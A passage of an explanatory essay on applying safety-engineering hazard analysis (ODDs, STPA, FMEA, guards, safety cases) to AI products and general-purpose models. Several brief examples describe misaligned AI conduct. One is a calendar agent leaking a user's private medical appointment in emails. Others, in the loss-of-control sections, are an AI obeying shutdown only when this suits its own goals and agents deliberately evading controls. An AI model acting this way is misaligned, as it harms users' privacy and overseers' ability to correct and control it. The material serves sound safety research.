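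Some engineers now derive ODDs from data, because experts can't always write them in advance. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, start from recorded situations that belong to the ODD. Each is a point whose coordinates are measurements, such as an aircraft's altitude. For a new situation *x*, their method calculates a closeness αᵢ(*x*) between 0 and 1 to each of the *N* recorded points, and combines the results:

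α(*x*) = 1 − (1 − α₁(*x*)) × (1 − α₂(*x*)) × … × (1 − α_N(*x*))

If *x* has a closeness of 0.5 to two points and 0 to all the others, it scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. It counts as inside the ODD if its score reaches a set threshold. The method shrinks the reach of points near any situation known to lie outside the ODD until that situation scores below the threshold. Christensen and colleagues tried this on artificial data and on a real case from aviation.

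The method needs a fixed set of numerical measurements, and someone has to decide which recorded situations to include. A developer could convert chat messages into numbers, but similar messages can carry very different risks. For example, a nurse and a poisoner might ask about a lethal dose in the same words. Records of past conversations also can't establish what the model can do safely, because they only show what people have asked for.

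Another approach adds probabilities to the ODD. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, explains why with the example of a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94% on a test with 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on one with 100 cats and 900 dogs. Wiesbrock puts the ratio of dogs to cats in Germany at about 3 to 4, which gives an accuracy of 90.7%. Tests therefore have to contain each situation about as often as it occurs where the system is used. Wiesbrock shows how to model these frequencies for automatic trains, including how one condition affects another.

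This would be useful to a company that runs one AI product. The company could measure how often each kind of request occurs and test the model on the same mix. Those tests would also supply some of the failure rates that Khlaaf finds missing. But users of a general-purpose assistant can give it a new task without telling anyone, and its overall accuracy may then change even though the model has not.

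### Guards and usage policies

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, doubt that anyone can assure an AI component to the level that critical systems need, so they surround it with simpler guards that engineers can assure by conventional methods. A single guard may intervene too often or too crudely, for instance by slamming on the brakes, so they suggest several, each for a smaller part of the operational design domain (ODD), or "micro-ODD". In heavy traffic, a guard could use radar to trigger emergency braking, while on a highway another could use cameras to look further ahead and reduce the speed. A detector would work out which micro-ODD the car is in and select the guard, so engineers would have to assure the detector as well.

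Bloomfield and Rushby think hazard analysis is feasible for a product with a specific function, and that the product can also block some dangers of the underlying model. For example, a medical advice service doesn't need to query its language model about making chemical weapons, and its designers can make such queries impossible.

Bloomfield and Rushby are much more pessimistic about guards for the general-purpose model. A request to rewrite a text may come from a non-native speaker who wants better English or from a plagiarist, and a guard may be unable to distinguish the two. Bloomfield and Rushby partly blame how language models work, which they describe as statistical association without a model of the world. That description underrates current models, but the example still holds. A more intelligent guard would have the same difficulty because it would still lack information about the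 user.

AI agents can sometimes check their surroundings. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required for Safe LLM Agent* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's operational design domain (ODD) as the set of world states in which the agent is certified to act. Its example is a care robot that a language model directs to visit three rooms. One room is closed for a clinical procedure, so the system blocks that visit. A badly lit corridor is still inside the ODD as long as the robot stays below a speed limit. If the robot leaves the ODD, the safety guarantees for its later actions no longer hold. The design is a proposal, and the example is an easy case for it because the robot has sensors and a short list of duties in one building.

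A chatbot has no such surroundings to check, but its developer may publish a usage policy that prohibits certain uses, which could be regarded as a kind of ODD. Skoglund and colleagues distinguish a restrictive ODD, which includes only the conditions on a list, from a permissive one, which includes everything except the listed exclusions. A policy that consists of prohibitions is permissive. For cars, the choice between the two forms makes little difference, because engineers can convert one into the other with the same list of road features. Nobody has a comparable list of tasks for a general-purpose model, so a permissive policy allows every dangerous use that its writers did not think of.

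A policy also needs some way to detect when people break it. NHTSA's analysts faced this problem with cars that control their own steering and speed but still need an attentive driver. Owner's manuals warn drivers to stay alert, but there were several reports of drivers who did not. The analysts therefore rated the five hazards for these cars twice. If the design ensured that the driver paid attention, four were at level B and one was at D. If it did not, all five were at D, despite the warnings in the manual.

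By the same reasoning, a usage policy without monitoring deserves little credit in a safety analysis. A monitored policy can work as an ODD for hazards visible in the conversation, such as a request for instructions to make a nerve agent, but it works badly when the danger depends on who is asking and why. The provider of a specific product can sometimes find that out, for example by giving accounts only to hospital staff.

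## What happened when hazard analysis was tried on AI systems?

Since 2022, several groups have tried hazard analysis on AI systems. Most chose a specific setting first, such as a ward for premature babies or an office calendar, so their results apply more to AI products than to general-purpose AI. A few treated an AI developer as the system to be analyzed.

### Practitioners' first impressions

For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies between June and August 2022. The participants worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning, and only two were engineers. Shalaleh Rismani introduced two methods in about five minutes each, using a new surgical technique as the example for STPA and a car tyre for FMEA, the older method of listing and scoring failures. For another ten minutes per method, participants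 discussed how they would apply it to an AI system they had assessed before.

The practitioners liked the structure of hazard analysis. Their own practice was largely improvised. They brainstormed possible harms, read whatever research they had time for, and devised new tests for each project. One manager thought a control diagram would help limit the analysis, which otherwise kept expanding.

But participants doubted that FMEA or STPA would work for a system with no defined application or many different ones, such as a large language model. One researcher pointed out that a large model's functions have no clear boundaries inside it, which is a problem for FMEA because it starts from a list of functions. Another said it was very difficult to get people to write down a model of an entire machine learning system, which STPA requires in its second step.

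They also expected resistance at work. Companies reward product teams for launching products, and a safety review can delay a launch. One product manager said these methods were so far from the existing engineering culture that companies would have to hire "an entirely new type of person".

These were first impressions from people with no expertise in safety engineering, and nobody completed an analysis. Their main doubt still deserves some weight, because Khlaaf, a safety engineer, raised the same one a few months later.

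An earlier study by Martelaro and colleagues was more negative. As Rismani and colleagues summarise it, the researchers interviewed eight people and concluded that existing hazard analysis tools cannot readily support machine learning. They blamed weak incentives, the pace of the industry, and teams that underestimate how much work a robust system takes, but still thought the field needed frameworks of this kind.

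### A picture generator and a filmmaker

In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) then applied both methods to text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written descriptions. Such a model can draw almost anything, but the researchers limited their analysis to one user, a filmmaker who makes storyboards for a client's video.

Rismani and colleagues held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who develop, evaluate or release text-to-image models. They then analysed three stages separately: preparing the training data, combining the model with prompt and image filters, and a filmmaker's use of the finished product. Rismani led all six analyses and spent 10 to 12 hours on each.

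| Stage | Failure modes found with FMEA | Unsafe control actions found with STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with filters | 14 | 16 |
| The filmmaker's use | 11 | 9 |

Each column adds up to 47, but that isn't evidence that the methods are equally good, because the researchers didn't try to make the lists complete.

For the training data, the researchers began FMEA with six filtering steps and asked how each filter could fail: by doing nothing, removing too little or too much, or doing something unintended. They realised that the filter for removing non-English text might also remove new English words. Such words often come from marginalised groups, so the model might be unable to draw what artists from those groups ask for. The researchers also found this problem with STPA, because designing a filter is one of the control actions in the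 diagram.

Only STPA revealed problems between teams. In one, the staff responsible for ethics send their filtering requirements too late for the product team to use. This could lead to all three hazards the researchers listed for that stage: training data that is low in quality, harmful, or lacking in diversity. In another, the product team never sees the results from the filter that checks finished images, so it lacks feedback it needs to set the model's limits.

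This fits Leveson's claim that STPA finds organisational causes older methods miss. But part of the difference comes from what the researchers chose to analyse. Their FMEA covered the filtering steps and the software's functions. If they had listed "send the requirements to the product team" as a step, FMEA would have prompted them to ask what happens when that step goes wrong.

The researchers compared their results with published work and found that some of the problems appeared new. They acknowledge that this is weak validation, because nobody knows whether failures that have not yet happened ever will. None of the researchers had ten years' experience in safety engineering, and the models' developers contributed information but did not take part in the analysis.

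They also left out the model's architecture because they found it hard to divide into components or draw as a control structure. As a result, the study found hazards in almost everything except the model. They consider it an advantage that the method works without details of the model, and it is one for a company that buys a model from someone else.

### The sepsis alert

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, turned this experience into PHASE, a guide to STPA for people who analyse AI without training in system safety. They based it on three cases. The first was a Dutch project that used linear regression, a simple statistical method, to warn doctors about sepsis in premature babies. The second was a Canadian project in which an AI system learns to adjust a diabetic patient's insulin doses, and the third was the storyboards again. For each case, they drew three system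 boundaries and a control diagram for each boundary.

The sepsis model estimates how likely a baby is to develop the condition, before any doctor suspects it. The doctor then decides whether to order tests. One path through the analysis goes like this:

1. **Loss:** a baby dies or suffers an injury.
2. **Hazard:** the doctor misdiagnoses the baby.
3. **Unsafe control action:** the doctor orders the wrong test, or orders a blood test too late.
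4. **Loss scenario:** the alarm goes off, but the doctor doesn't understand the reason for it.

An engineer could derive a requirement from this, such as that the alert must show which measurements set it off. Testing the model's accuracy would not lead to that requirement, because the alert in this scenario may be correct.

To draw the diagram, the analysts also had to ask how much authority the software has. The alert is feedback if doctors may ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, it is a control action and the software sits above the doctor in the hierarchy. Two hospitals using the same model could therefore need different control structures.

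Drawing a second boundary, around data collection, revealed a different problem. The data team might train the model on variables that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis. The model could then score well in tests by picking up that suspicion, but be useless for warning doctors who don't already suspect sepsis.

Rismani and colleagues found that the steps of STPA "readily apply" to AI, with a few adaptations. The list of losses needed the most help, and they recommend that analysts draw on published lists of algorithmic harms, on regulations, and on the people the system affects. *RL-STPA* (2026) puts more emphasis on adaptation, at least for systems that learn by trial and error. The steps need reinterpreting because in an ordinary machine they correspond to parts that engineers designed, and a learned control policy has no such parts.

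The PHASE team had trouble drawing a boundary around the model itself, because a system boundary should enclose what people can control. Developers choose a model's architecture and training data, but they don't control, and sometimes don't understand, what the model learns.

The finding that STPA readily applies is compatible with Dobbe's earlier warning about AI's flexibility, because all three cases involved systems with a set use. None involved an AI agent, meaning a system that takes actions on its own to complete a task. The authors expect PHASE to help with agents by showing where people lack control, but they didn't test this.

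Four graduate students tested the readability of a draft of the guide, and their feedback made its wording clearer. The test did not show whether beginners find the hazards that matter. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), other researchers asked beginners only to map the system, because STPA is so complex, and later used the results in a full analysis.

### A calendar agent

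Agents are closer to the way many people now use general-purpose models. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA for an agent that resolves calendar clashes. The agent has three tools, for listing events, changing them and sending emails. In the paper's example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells colleagues by email what the appointment is for.

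Doshi et al. listed everyone the agent affects and what those people value, then defined a loss for each value. The user values privacy, and the user's colleagues value hearing about changes promptly. The two resulting requirements are that the agent must leave private reasons out of its emails unless the user authorises them, and that it must promptly tell every attendee about a change. Doshi et al. didn't draw a control diagram, so their method is a shortened version of STPA.

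They then translated the requirements into rules for a program outside the agent, which would check each tool call before it runs. The program blocks some calls, requires others, allows some automatically, and asks the user about the rest. To test the design, they modeled it in Alloy, a formal modeling language whose software searches every sequence of steps up to a set length. The software quickly found a sequence in which private data reached an email when the rules were left out, but it found none with the rules in place, and the agent could still reschedule meetings.

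This goes further than the earlier trials, which ended with lists of hazards, but the guarantee covers a model of the design and depends on correct labels. If the calendar incorrectly labels the appointment's title as public, the program will let the email through.

Doshi and colleagues deliberately chose an agent with one task. They argue that general-purpose agents are difficult to secure because precise safety requirements are hard to state for such a wide scope. An agent with email, a web browser and a user who may ask for anything needs rules for combinations of tools and purposes that nobody has listed.

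### Wider boundaries

Another way to deal with generality is to analyse a whole class of AI systems at once. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools that help engineers carry out safety analyses. The controllers include the language model, the software that checks its output, and the engineer on call. The hazards include releasing a report with unresolved errors and failing to log a call to the model. The class may contain many products, but they all do roughly the same job.

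Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, examined a much broader class. STAMP, the theory behind STPA, treats accidents as failures of control, so it seems well suited to the concern that people could lose control of advanced AI. They used a single loop in which a human controls, and receives feedback from, a process that contains an AI system. For each part of the loop, they listed ways the AI could make control fail. For instance, the human may be too slow to keep up, or the AI may have goals of its own and obey a shutdown command only when doing so doesn't interfere with those goals.

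The result is a table of causes that engineers can use as prompts in the last step of STPA, much like the "deviation classes" that the York engineers proposed. But the table gives the hazard only as a placeholder, "System safety constraint X not met", so engineers have to work out X for their own system. Without knowing the application, a developer can list many ways for control to fail but not what the control is supposed to prevent, which is close to Dobbe's objection.

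Barrett and colleagues tried the table on an invented case in which an intelligence agency uses AI agents to look for bomb threats in chats. They found it straightforward to use, but they had written both the table and the example, and they did not compare it with another method. They also covered only systems in operation, and left out groups of interacting agents and AI that improves itself. They say it is an open question whether the approach works for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. They think that if engineers can't draw an effective control structure for such a system even on paper, this could at least show them that they shouldn't build it.

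In 2024, staff at what is now the UK's AI Security Institute used one of Leveson's generic diagrams as a starting point for modelling how people might lose control of AI.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed a whole company as a single system, using a generic AI developer whose staff use an AI coding agent. They combined STPA with two related methods. One is used to find responsibilities missing from an organisation's plans. The other, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), is used to find ways that ordinary variation in people's work can combine to produce a dangerous state even when nothing has failed.

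Hazard analysis showed that developers' published safety frameworks leave some responsibilities unassigned, that a correct intervention can come too late to help, and that safeguards can gradually stop matching the model. Testing the model alone would not have revealed any of these problems. Mylius had reached a similar conclusion in 2025, when a structured analysis identified human and organisational causes that a less structured one might miss.

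STPA needed little adaptation. FRAM normally assumes that technology behaves consistently, but Carlucci and colleagues had to drop that assumption for AI agents. FRAM also assumes that everyone in the system is trying to do the job properly, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately evades its controls.

The analysis relies entirely on public documents, so a responsibility that no published framework assigns may well belong to someone inside the company. The authors say they haven't confirmed that the hazards they found occur in practice. They used a language model to generate candidate scenarios, and expect other analysts would have drawn a different control structure and found different hazards.

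Limiting the analysis to the company made it manageable, because a company has a short list of losses. Carlucci and colleagues listed six, including the loss of proprietary information and of control over the company's own code. They excluded losses to society, but acknowledged that this appears to understate the stakes. A coding agent used inside one company also has known users and a known job. When the developer sells the same model to the public, neither is known, and the analysis of the company doesn't cover what customers do with the model.

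### Missing comparisons

None of the main trials had separate teams apply different methods to the same AI system. The text-to-image study comes closest, but Rismani led both analyses, so lessons from one could influence the other. None of these researchers checked their predictions against later accidents.

Someone could now run blind comparisons on AI systems, like those that Leveson and Thomas describe for conventional ones. For example, they could withhold several incidents from Anthropic's account of Claude's actions on real websites and see whether analysts predict them. The predictions would have to be specific, though. One hazard that Carlucci and colleagues list, that safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities, would fit almost any incident.

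Kroll and colleagues also consider it an open question whether STAMP is as useful for AI as it has been elsewhere. They warn that an analysis is valid only within the frame the analysts choose, and that the more detailed it is, the more easily people will mistake a system that passes it for a safe one. A company that commissioned a thorough STPA of its coding agent might wrongly conclude that the model it sells is safe.

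### What developers do

Mylius wrote in 2025 that leading AI companies did not describe in detail any structured way of finding hazards. Their safety frameworks mentioned workshops with experts, internal discussions and forecasts.

OpenAI has since turned to a different part of safety engineering, the safety case. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called safety cases an aspiration, because new and complex behaviour at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power. Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out different protections for each stage of a model's life: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring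 while staff use the model, and safeguards against misuse and misalignment after release.

A safety case is an argument that the developer has controlled the known hazards, so it can be convincing on every point and still omit the hazard that causes the accident. Mylius therefore argues that a safety case can't provide a high level of assurance unless a systematic search for hazards comes first.

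A developer with a complete list of hazards would still need more evidence about the model. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but it called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". STPA could help Anthropic identify what a misaligned model might do and which controls would have to stop it, but the company would still have to study the model to find out whether it is misaligned.
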